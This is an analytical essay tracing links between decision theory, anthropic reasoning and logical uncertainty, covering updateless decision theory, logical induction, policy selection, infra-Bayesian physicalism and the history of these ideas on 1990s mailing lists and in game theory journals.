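If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the agent can follow the predictor's whole search step by step. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both gets it $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it can prove that taking both gets it $1,000 and can't prove that anything gets it more. It takes both boxes in each case, and the predictor proves this and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore gets only $1,000, though it arguably isn't making a mistake, since its axioms don't let it prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

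Slepnev argued that the agent can't simply decide not to run the simulation, because the versions of UDT then available had no concept of when to stop thinking. Nor can it run the simulation and ignore the result. Even UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy in advance, uses every mathematical fact it can work out while comparing policies, and the prediction is one of those facts. These versions seem to lack logical updatelessness, which means choosing by a prior that ignores the mathematical facts an agent has since computed as well as its observations.

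The case for ignoring a calculation is stronger here than in Nesov's mugging, because the prediction depends on what kind of agent you are. An agent that takes one box whatever its simulation shows will find that the simulated predictor fills the box. In the mugging, the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 whatever policy you adopt, so if you pay, you pay for the sake of a world that could never have existed.

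The agent in Drescher's problem already knows exactly what the predictor does, so more accurate probabilities for mathematical facts wouldn't help it. It instead needs a decision rule for which of its calculations to use.

### Whether logical uncertainty needs decision theory

Researchers who study logical uncertainty also borrow from decision theory, most obviously when they use bets to test beliefs. The classic defence of the laws of probability relies on bets with a bookmaker, and logical induction relies on trades in a market. Dai described the field as the study of how one should bet on mathematical statements that nobody can yet prove or disprove.

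The most a halfer will pay for Sleeping Beauty's ticket depends on the halfer's decision theory, so a bet alone doesn't measure belief. But the decision theory matters here only because Beauty makes the same bet twice if the coin lands tails. If you make a single bet on a digit of pi, with no copies or predictors involved, the most you should pay is the same under CDT and EDT. A theory of logical uncertainty can therefore use such bets without assuming either one.

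Probabilities for mathematical facts could also be tested without bets. If you assign a probability of one in ten to each of a thousand remote digits of pi being a 7, someone with a faster computer can check whether about a hundred of them are. You can do well or badly on that test without making any decision that depends on the answers.

Decision theory is harder to avoid when a reasoner has limited time, because it has to choose which calculations to run. Savage complained that calculating a digit of pi might cost more than the prize. Someone using a theory of logical uncertainty to make decisions may also want things from it that a bookmaker wouldn't. Dai's algorithm needs probabilities for what would follow from outputs it won't give, and the argument for paying in Nesov's mugging requires an agent to keep its old probabilities after it has computed the answers. These are reasons to want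 a particular kind of theory, but they don't show that someone working on the probability of a digit of pi has to solve decision theory first.

The dependence is much closer for statements about what the reasoner itself will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see your map and build the road to prove it wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, a belief can make itself true. An agent that believes taking the $10 would get it nothing takes the $5, which makes its belief formally true. An agent that believes each bill is worth its face value takes the $10, and is also right. Accuracy in this sense favours neither belief, although the first costs the agent $5.

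## Transfer: what progress on logical uncertainty settled for the other two

If one theory underlies all three problems, a real advance on one of them should carry over to the others. For example, James Clerk Maxwell's equations described electricity and magnetism, and turned out to explain light as well. Logical uncertainty is a useful test case because it had a clear advance in 2016, when five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction. Others soon tried to build a theory of choice on it.

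A result about logical uncertainty could carry over to decision theory and anthropics in two ways. Logical induction might itself settle how to choose, or what to believe about one's position, as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism also settled what light is. That would support a common theory. Logical induction might instead only supply an input that the other two problems lacked. That would not support a common theory, because we would expect it if each problem simply needed results from the others.

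### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices. Each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Every day the inductor posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

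*Logical Induction* illustrates the central idea with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, and that is the most it ever risks, because every share it holds or buys after that is worth $1. After 1,000 days it is $500 ahead, and its gains have no limit.

The traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Each day, you value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems still allow. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

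Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove either one alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one set of ten must be worth $10. Traders can exploit a market that keeps offering those prices, so a logical inductor has to raise them.

The paper gives an algorithm for setting such prices. It combines the orders of more and more traders, and looks each day for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. This works only if traders respond gradually to changes in price. Otherwise a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would buy it at 49 cents and sell it at 50.

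Several guarantees follow from the one criterion:

- **Convergence.** The price of each sentence settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The prices that the market approaches obey the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem.
- **Learning ahead of proof.** Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. You could check any one input by running the program, though it might take ages. The price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches $1 by day n.
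- **Sensible frequencies.** If the remote digits of pi look random to every efficient trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Logical induction now gives an answer to what "a 60% chance" of a theorem might mean. But its guarantees concern the long run, so you could replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't decide which calculations are worth doing. It is also unclear how well it handles questions about impossible cases, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians can often answer such questions sensibly.

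### First attempts at updateless choice

After the paper appeared, one researcher set out in *Universal Inductors* to make a logically updateless version of UDT. The obvious way to turn an inductor into an agent is to have it estimate each act's payoff from the market's prices and take the act with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the problems with this approach.

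The first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of untaken acts. In the five-and-ten problem, some logical inductors lead the agent to take the $5 every time. A trader can bet that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and as long as the agent never takes it, the trader never loses money. The second obstacle is that the agent has no way to set aside what it has computed, as Nesov's mugging seems to require.

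*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an unsuccessful way around the second obstacle. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that sees no theorems, and conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic makes it behave like a logical inductor for arithmetic. The hope was that an agent could choose its policy before this conditioning, just as UDT chooses a policy before conditioning on observations. This didn't work because the agent was unsure which axioms were true, but updatelessness required it to be unsure what its computations would return.

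*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether anyone can separate that second kind of ignorance from the rest of mathematics. Suppose Omega will pay you $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, provided you would have paid $1 if it had been 0. An advanced inductor already knows the digit. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying costs the inductor nothing, because Omega will never ask for the $1, and the policy may earn it $2. If the digit is 0, the inductor refuses to pay.

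As in Nesov's mugging, the result depends on how Omega alters the calculation. The traders in the market calculate pi in countless ways, including some nobody has invented yet, so Omega might alter the obvious calculations and miss the others. Two inductors with the same beliefs could then get different payments because one uses more obscure methods to calculate pi. The essay concludes that the problem has more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

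It also gives a case in which learning more before choosing a policy is better. A fair coin decides the first of two bits, and the second matches it three times in four. The same $2 mugging depends on the second bit. Always agreeing to pay is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. Looking at the first bit and agreeing only if it is 1 is worth ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1), or about $0.63. This holds if Omega keeps the first bit fixed when it imagines the second being different. An agent should therefore learn everything Omega keeps fixed before committing to a policy, but it needs to know which facts those are.

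### Choosing a rule early and following it later

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a compromise. To act on day n, an agent uses the inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which here means a program that turns the prices on day n into an act. Occasionally it tries a random policy instead. It then runs the inductor up to day n and follows the policy. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using the prices from about day 20.

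Dai had suggested something similar in 2011, in a proposal later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. An agent using UDT2 chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Dai's example was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player has far more computing time. The faster player may simulate the slower one, learn its move and then defect. Both would do better by turning themselves early on into a program that cooperates only if the other player has become the same program.

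Policy selection gives good answers to many of the problems that had troubled earlier theories:

- In the five-and-ten problem, the random trials teach the agent that the $10 bill is worth $10.
- In Nesov's mugging, it pays, provided the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n).
- In Drescher's problem, it takes one box, provided it chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction and the predictor can work out which policy it chooses.
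- It ignores the researcher's demand about the scandal, because no policy for answering such letters changes the chance of a scandal.

Yet Demski called it a "dirty trick", because everything depends on f and the theory gives no way to choose it. If day f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay. If it is too early, the agent commits itself based on prices that may be nonsense. Richard Ngo later suggested using a still earlier day, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the prices of day f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, replied that this gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves more of the decision to a less informed state. To choose the right moment for every problem, you would already have to know which information you would want to ignore.

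The Troll Bridge problem may also defeat policy selection, however slowly f grows. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely, but if it crosses as one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only in a random trial, so crossing really would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, and it stops crossing. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

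### When every agent wants to move first

By 2019, Demski thought the trouble went beyond the choice of f. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) argued that UDT had failed to extend to logical uncertainty and to games with several players, and that the two failures were related. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so an updateless agent wants to settle its policy before it has thought much. But logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed that quickly.

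In games, the same wish leads to a race. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an ordinary driver who sees this has to swerve. When both are updateless, each tries to commit first, so they compete to make the less informed decision.

More intelligence doesn't necessarily help an agent. A comment on the essay describes a driving version of Slepnev's number game, in which a human drives straight because a UDT agent that can simulate human decisions will foresee this and swerve.

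Players who meet repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other. An agent that commits to a policy in advance gives up this chance to learn, and two such agents may not start from the same prior. Demski still thought an agent should ignore observations when choosing a policy. Ignoring computations no longer seemed to him to make sense, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

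Soto and Demski spent part of 2023 trying to formalise logical updatelessness with logical inductors, and ran into several of these problems. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, presents the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent whose later actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but others may exploit that dependence. Ignoring what it learns makes the agent harder to exploit, but it may then do something foolish. Which is better depends on what the agent expects to encounter, so agents with different priors will adopt different policies and may clash.

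Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They react to it as their past selves would have wanted, and nobody should gain by punishing them for having learned something. Soto agreed with this description but replied that the past self still has to use the prior it happens to have to decide how later acts should depend on information.

They also disagreed about whether very intelligent agents would find a way to cooperate. Soto compared the problem to Go, where a program that improves can beat humans more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Better reasoning likewise gives agents new ways to cooperate and new ways to cheat, so they may still cooperate, but it isn't safe to assume they will.

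One reader suggested giving up on the logical half of the project. An agent could ignore its observations when choosing a policy but use every computation it performs. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and would lose only in cases like Nesov's mugging, which may be rare. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between observing and computing, and pointed out that other agents might not follow the same rule. Agents that commit first could then easily exploit one that always responds to what it computes.

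The reader was willing to accept that loss, and the suggestion seems to me a reasonable practical compromise. But it would also mean that UDT's answer to anthropic puzzles shouldn't extend to mathematical facts, and a single theory would need to explain why.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) listed seven open problems and wondered whether UDT was on the right track at all. Vanessa Kosoy replied that all seven reduce to two unfinished pieces of her research programme, the main rival attempt at a theory of all three subjects.

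An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution that gives every event one probability as in ordinary Bayesianism. The set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent too small to model everything. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations, and the agent's values concern which computations the world runs. The agent can then treat a copy or simulation of itself as another place where the world runs its program, and a digit of pi as another unknown that its hypotheses cover.

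The first unfinished piece is the monotonicity principle. The theory can represent only values on which running an additional computation never makes things worse. That is hard to accept if the computation is somebody in agony. According to Kosoy, human values can be reconciled with the principle only if experiences worse than death don't matter or don't exist, and only the best-off of your copies counts. She disliked this option, though she didn't rule it out.

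She saw two alternatives. Mathematicians might find a replacement for the "bridge transform", the part of the theory that leads to the principle, or one could treat people as a different kind of agent, one outside the physical world it models. If a new transform allowed any values, anthropic questions would again become questions about preferences, as in UDT. If people are agents of the other kind, they could learn by observation which copy they are, but the laws of physics wouldn't necessarily determine the answer.

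The second piece, which Kosoy calls haggling, concerns games. She applied it to a puzzle on Dai's list about CDT agents in a population that mostly follows UDT. Suppose nine UDT agents and one CDT agent meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, and nobody can tell who is who. If the UDT agents cooperate, each can expect 8/9 × 2, or about 1.78. The CDT agent gets 3, but would get only 2 if it converted to UDT. A CDT agent that cares about its payoff would therefore stay with CDT, which weakens a major argument for UDT.

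Haggling agents each start by demanding the best payoff they could hope for, then slowly lower their demands. When a group finds a joint plan that satisfies its members, they settle on it and the rest keep haggling. In a three-player version of the puzzle, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it can defect while they cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore become a stubborn haggler without losing anything. But if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

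Kosoy thought some dependence on the opponent was unavoidable. Any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock always goes straight, while two identical sensible drivers have to settle for something like a coin toss. The rock does better against a sensible driver than another sensible driver does, but this is hardly a reason to become a rock. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, so the CDT agent's position is more puzzling than the rock's.

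While working through the details, Kosoy found she had been confused about haggling and withdrew some of her earlier claims, including that it always leads to efficient outcomes. She conceded that Dai's problems were open, but still thought progress so far supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai thought there was a good chance the approach would fail or get stuck, and would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy was content for priors to be subjective, within limits.

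### Dai's seven problems since 2023

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove some of the results that UDT's supporters had long expected. They ask when an agent would choose to keep its own decision rule. Löb's theorem had been an obstacle in earlier work on agents that reason by proof, but Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

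They show that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites itself, provided that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Under that condition, any such policy has an equally valuable counterpart that behaves the same way without the rewriting. For the original UDT1, they must also assume that the agent never gets stuck on a poor policy because of what it expects itself to do elsewhere, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

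The condition about outward behaviour leaves out some of the hardest cases. In one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has decided to take one box by then. Someone who thinks for longer and then takes one box finds it empty, so what you get depends on how long you think as well as on what you do.

| Dai's problem | Work that bears on it |
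|---|---|
| People seem to have indexical values, but UDT assumes they don't | Kosoy expects copies to settle conflicts by bargaining. The 2025 theorems still give the agent one utility function for all situations. |
| Agents race to commit first, and nobody knows how to make logical updatelessness work | Policy selection depends on f. Soto argues that no rule suits every prior. The 2025 theorems take the prior as given. |
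| Are rival anthropic views really different preferences, and where would those come from? | *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends SIA and SSA as rules of belief. Kosoy's answer depends on monotonicity. |
| CDT agents can do better in a population that mostly follows UDT | Haggling gives answers that vary with the players. The 2025 theorems concern agents that already follow UDT. |
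| Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents | Kosoy has a partial theory of haggling. Soto argues that differing priors can prevent cooperation. |
| People can't read their own source code, so how can they judge logical correlations? | Cooper and colleagues (2024) and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) use the possibility of being simulated instead. Someone still has to specify how the predictor responds. |
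| How should one define logical conditionals or counterfactuals? | Demski and colleagues (2025) condition on "I do this", which works if the agent doesn't already know its policy. |

None of this work fully solves any of the seven problems. The sixth has perhaps seen the most progress, since a person can wonder whether they are in a simulation without reading any source code. But that progress came from work on self-locating belief, and logical induction did not contribute to it.

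Logical induction helped decision theory by giving researchers a definite replacement for the unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine in Dai's algorithm, at least for assigning probabilities to unknown facts. Demski could then state policy selection precisely and work out what it would eventually do. But the early choice of policy and the random trials had to come from outside logical induction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also drops the assumption that an agent can perform every relevant computation, but it uses its own theory of choice.

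Progress on logical uncertainty seems to have given anthropics only a way to set initial probabilities. Logical induction can justify starting at 50% when a digit of pi determines the colours of Yudkowsky's rooms, but it does not help choose between SIA and SSA.

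## The historical record: shared discoveries and separate progress

Researchers had linked the three problems well before logical induction existed, and many of the dated messages in which they did so survive. If people who had no contact with each other kept finding the same links, the links probably come from the problems themselves, but if they were all on the same mailing lists, shared habits of thought might explain the agreement just as well.

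### From a puzzle about clones to updateless choice

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai lists interests by approximate age: science at 10, the philosophy of science at 15, probability theory at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35. At 20, Dai thought that Bayesian probability with a universal prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can describe, seemed to solve the philosophy of science. Puzzles about copying and forgetting then cast doubt on this solution. Dai wondered where probability theory came from, and found that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived it from decision theory.

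Dai's old messages show the interests overlapping more than this. In September 1997 Dai put a puzzle to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. You take a sleeping pill, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes you both in identical rooms. On tails, you wake up without having been copied. Dai saw two possible sets of answers:

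| Question | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that you are the clone? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| How likely is it that the coin landed heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| How likely is heads once you learn you are not the clone? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This problem is Sleeping Beauty with heads and tails swapped and a clone in place of the second waking, and it was posed more than two years before Elga's paper. SSA gives set A and SIA gives set B. Yudkowsky (1997) chose A in *Re: copying related probability question*, reasoning that the subject has learned nothing about the toss.

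Dai (1997) defended B with a bet. Someone who answers 1/3 to the last question should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But the experimenter can offer this bet to the original every time, and the coin is fair, so the original loses 75 cents on average. Bostrom soon pointed out that the puzzle was closely related to the Doomsday argument. Dai agreed, and liked that the reference class was clear here, namely your potential clones.

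By the ages Dai gives, decision theory should have come up in about 2003, but it came up after only six months. In March 1998 Dai asked whether probability means anything outside decision theory. He thought it didn't, which seemed to make it circular to use probabilities to choose a decision theory. In *Re: probability and decision theory*, Finney (1998) suggested studying which theories would evolve, and suspected that the copying puzzles might lie outside the area where probability works well.

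By then Dai had started a second mailing list, which its January 1998 announcement described as a place to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. This idea led to another problem, which Dai raised in a message that Bostrom (1998) quoted and disputed in *Re: predictions*. The effects of a choice are normally the things that wouldn't have happened without it. But if every possible universe exists, the whole collection is fixed, so there is no alternative collection in which you choose differently. This problem closely resembles that of logical counterfactuals, which Dai's 2009 algorithm left unsolved.

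The following year, Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, brought in logical uncertainty by imagining a machine that computes a remote digit of pi, then creates one person if it is odd and ten if it is even. If you find yourself in that universe, should you think the digit is more likely to be even? Under SIA, you should be 10/11 sure that it is even. Dai liked this version because it avoided the question of what makes a coin "fair".

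### UDASSA and its replacement

Dai had also proposed a theory of anthropic reasoning, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces to a January 1999 message. Others later called it UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-sampling assumption". It gives a weight to each observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. The weight roughly halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that picks out that moment. Such a program would probably describe a world and then a location in it. If another person in your world has a location that takes ten more bits to describe than yours, their weight is about 1/1,024 of yours. A single rule therefore covers both which world you are in and who you are in it.

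Dai later abandoned UDASSA. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints two messages from 2007 in which he explained why. In the first, Dai describes a mad scientist who has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you are right. If there are 91 of you, all must give the same answer.

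Suppose there are 91 copies of you if a ten-sided die landed on 0, and one if it landed on any other number. Counting copies, you should be 91% sure that it landed on 0. But guessing "not 0" supports your family nine times out of ten. Dai concluded that your decision should depend on the weights of the outcomes you care about, not on your own weight.

Hal Finney, a regular on the list, objected in the original 2007 thread that if the scientist made 91 different people instead of copies, you would still think you were probably in the larger group. You would also still guess "not 0" for your family's sake, so the example doesn't show that the belief is wrong. As in the green rooms, many observers share one payoff. A later reader objected instead that picking out one of about 90 copies takes roughly 6.5 extra bits, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of about 90. The copying would then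 leave the total weight of the 0 result roughly unchanged, and UDASSA would give that result a probability of 10%, not 91%.

Dai makes a better case in the second message. There are infinitely many universal computers for measuring a program's length, and no obvious reason to prefer one. The theory also rules out worlds that no program can compute. Dai tried basing the weights on set theory, which covers more of mathematics, but then had to choose a set theory. In the end Dai treated the weights as measures of how much one cares about different outcomes. This removes the need for one correct set of weights but, as with UDT's prior, leaves open which weights to have.

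Dai had described a replacement six years earlier, in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001). Dai imagined an oracle with no consciousness that answers questions to achieve some goal. It simulates all possible worlds, finds every instance of itself that is considering the same question, and works out, for each possible answer, what would happen if they all gave it. It then gives the best answer. Dai suggested that people could do the same, and wouldn't need to ask how likely it was that a coin had landed heads.

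This was most of UDT, eight years before UDT itself. The physicist Jacques Mallah objected that anthropic reasoning is for finding things out, while decision theory is for getting what you want. Dai answered that without a decision theory, nothing would constrain anthropic reasoning, and you could believe anything that had no effect on your actions. Carlsmith later took a position similar to Mallah's.

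Dai didn't always see the link, though. In June 2002 Dai argued against SSA on the list, then withdrew the argument. Dai (2002) explained that it had left out game theory, which it needed because the copies' separate decisions affect each other's results.

### Twenty problems behind UDT

In June 2012 Dai published *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, which has 20 entries. They can be sorted like this:

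| Field | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Self-locating belief | Minds that can copy themselves; the Doomsday argument; Sleeping Beauty; the absent-minded driver; the Presumptuous Philosopher; anthropic reasoning for AIs that aren't sentient; the argument that we may be living in a simulation; indexical uncertainty in general; whether to expect to survive in some branch of a quantum universe | 9 |
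| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem; the smoking lesion; the Prisoner's Dilemma; counterfactual mugging; what decisions and their consequences are; how to choose if all possible worlds exist | 6 |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical uncertainty | 1 |
| None of the three | What probabilities are; universes that no program can compute; how to make an agent care about the world instead of its own inputs; building a friendly AI | 4 |

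The absent-minded driver and the copied minds could as easily go under decision theory, which would change the totals in the first two rows to seven and eight. But logical uncertainty has one entry on any reasonable count. Dai's reasoning mainly linked self-locating belief and choice, and logical uncertainty played a smaller part.

The list also comes from UDT's inventor, who wrote it three years after publishing the theory. It was unlikely to include puzzles that UDT didn't help with, so we can't use it to judge how often puzzles in these fields are linked.

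### The driver in the game theory journals

Game theorists found the link between self-location and planning by another route. In 1953 Harold Kuhn distinguished players who remember everything they have known and done from players who don't, and game theorists then mostly ignored the forgetful ones. One exception was John Isbell, who in 1957 described a forgetful player as an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different times. He also showed that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if a player can face the same situation twice without knowing it.

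Piccione and Rubinstein returned to the subject with the absent-minded driver. They had a working paper by 1994, and a journal published the final version in 1997 with several replies. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) classifies the replies by their answers to two questions: whether there is a planning stage before the drive, and whether the driver, at one intersection, can control what he does at another.

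Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, saw no paradox. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection. Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two agents, equally likely to act first, who each take the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that this allows a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. That solution has an expected payoff of 2, which no plan available to the original driver can match.

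They also asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist could ask a causal one the same question, but their survey of the replies never mentions Newcomb's problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein also came close to logical uncertainty. A driver who remembers every exit perfectly might still fail to realise that he is at the 17th, because he can't make the necessary inference. They also imagined a program that computes the rational strategy whenever the driver reaches an intersection. He can then carry out the result or replace the program with one that drives on with some fixed probability. If the program recommends the plan he made in the bar, and he assumes he kept the program at any earlier intersection, replacing it sometimes has a higher expected payoff,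 even though it seems that a rational driver should always keep it. They agreed with the economist Ken Binmore that the right approach would stay mysterious until there were satisfactory algorithmic models of players. Dai's 2009 theory started by treating the agent as a program.

Dai can't have influenced any of this, because the journal received Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in September 1995, two years before the clone puzzle. The journal issue could have influenced Dai, since it came out two months before the puzzle, but in the 1997 messages Dai discusses clones and the Doomsday argument without mentioning forgetful drivers.

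There was some contact between these lines of work later. In 2000 Elga credited Piccione and Rubinstein with a version of Sleeping Beauty and mentioned earlier unpublished work by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) recommended a paper by Barton Lipman on agents without logical omniscience. Lipman had also written one of the replies about the absent-minded driver.

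A month after publishing UDT, Dai asked in *the absent minded driver* why the game theorists hadn't found it. Under UDT, the driver carries out the plan he made in the bar. That plan passes Aumann and colleagues' test only if he can randomise, and if he can't, no choice passes. Dai guessed that the game theorists were trying to solve one case of inconsistency instead of many at once, and weren't thinking of a machine that could rewrite its own decision theory.

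The first guess would support working on the fields together. But Piccione and Rubinstein had already stated the principle behind the updateless answer, that you don't need to recheck a plan unless your information or preferences change. They thought this principle conflicted with another reasonable one, and declined to choose between the two.

### Decades of separate work

Meanwhile, philosophers made much progress on Newcomb's problem without any theory of self-location. On the causal side, Cooper and colleagues cite Lewis, Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, among others. Joyce's 1999 book gave CDT mathematical foundations comparable to those EDT already had. In 1989, twenty years before UDT, David Gauthier was judging acts by what an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The suggestion that you might be the predictor's simulation came more than 35 years after Nozick's paper, from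 Aaronson in 2005 and the statistician Radford Neal in 2006.

The Sleeping Beauty problem also developed apart from decision theory. Elga emphasised that his argument for 1/3, unlike one that Aumann and colleagues had used on a similar problem, didn't depend on betting. Lewis replied in 2001 with a defence of 1/2 that was also based on evidence and chance. Their disagreement led philosophers to work out rules for updating beliefs such as "it is Monday", and some of these rules don't use bets or utilities.

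Work on logical omniscience, which Hacking took up in 1967 after Good, later helped with a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. This is usually counted as strong evidence for the theory, but Clark Glymour asked in 1980 how a fact already certain could raise anyone's confidence in it. Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implied the orbit. The puzzle and Garber's answer don't involve predictors or copies.

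So each of the three fields could do useful work before it had the others' results. It may still need those results later, as the trouble over imperfect predictors suggests, but this early progress counts against the idea that studying the fields separately was a mistake from the start.

The online discoveries shouldn't count as several independent ones, because Dai, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Finney were already discussing these puzzles with one another in the late 1990s. Dai and Bostrom had discussed a device similar to the digit of pi that Yudkowsky used in 2009 to decide the room colours in his green-rooms problem, ten years before he used it. Even in this community, Dai estimates that each step lost 90–99% of the people who had followed the reasoning that far. One commenter on the 2023 essay described following a similar path and then deliberately turning back.

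The game theorists' work is the best evidence against the worry that a small community was seeing its own interests everywhere. They had different training and worked on different puzzles, but they also found that a choice can depend on which of several identical situations you think you are in. Aaronson and Neal reached a related conclusion from Newcomb's problem. But these cases all concern self-location and choice. Outside Dai's circle, the only links to logical uncertainty are a few remarks about inference and algorithms, and the fact that Lipman worked on both forgetfulness and logical omniscience.

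General philosophical ability doesn't seem to have been enough to find even the first link. Lewis helped to develop CDT and wrote a founding paper on self-locating belief. In that paper, as Elga recalls, he asked what happens to decision theory once beliefs can be about one's own position, and answered, "Not much." He may have lacked the right example, since the two gods in his paper have no decision to make. Dai's clones, the driver and the simulated player of Newcomb's problem all involve someone who faces the same decision more than once without knowing which time it is.

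## Measured answers: philosophers and language models on several puzzles at once

Lewis did important work on both choice and self-location, yet saw little connection between them. His career alone can't show whether the same ability lay behind both. Finding out would require testing many people, or many language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), on all three kinds of problem. No published test seems to do this, but several surveys and benchmarks cover parts of it.

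### What a single capacity predicts

If people solve all three kinds of problem with one capacity, their skills at the three should be more closely correlated than general ability can explain. We would expect some correlation anyway, because people who are clever, well educated or careful readers do better on almost any test.

Suppose that scores in decision theory and anthropic reasoning each correlate at 0.8 with general ability, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Even if the two skills had nothing else in common, they would then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the actual correlation were 0.70, the correlation among people of equal general ability would be (0.70 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.17. So even a correlation of 0.70 could be quite weak evidence for a special capacity shared by both skills.

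Controls of this kind can matter a lot. In *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, Byrd tested how well 1,299 people, some of them philosophers, reflect before answering. High scorers were more likely, for example, to be atheists and to accept harming one person to save several. Most links between reflection and philosophical views were no longer detectable once Byrd controlled for other factors.

Byrd's study concerned views, but a test of capacity needs to measure skill. "What does CDT recommend in Newcomb's problem?" tests skill, because it has a correct answer, which is to take both boxes. "Which would you take?" elicits a view, because experts disagree about it. Questions about Sleeping Beauty divide the same way. A halfer who follows SSA has to be 2/3 sure of heads on learning that it is Monday, and any other answer is a mistake, but whether to follow SSA is disputed.

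Agreement on disputed puzzles is not a sign of competence. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may understand the case for taking two or may never have heard it. Two people who agree on every disputed puzzle may both be right, or they may have learned their answers from the same teacher.

People asked about their attitude to a puzzle may answer a different problem from the one intended. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of Newcomb's problem. Most people took one box in the first and two in the second, which controlled better for the belief that a choice can affect the past. Some one-boxers in the first study may have thought that their choice would cause the money to be there, in which case CDT would also recommend taking one box.

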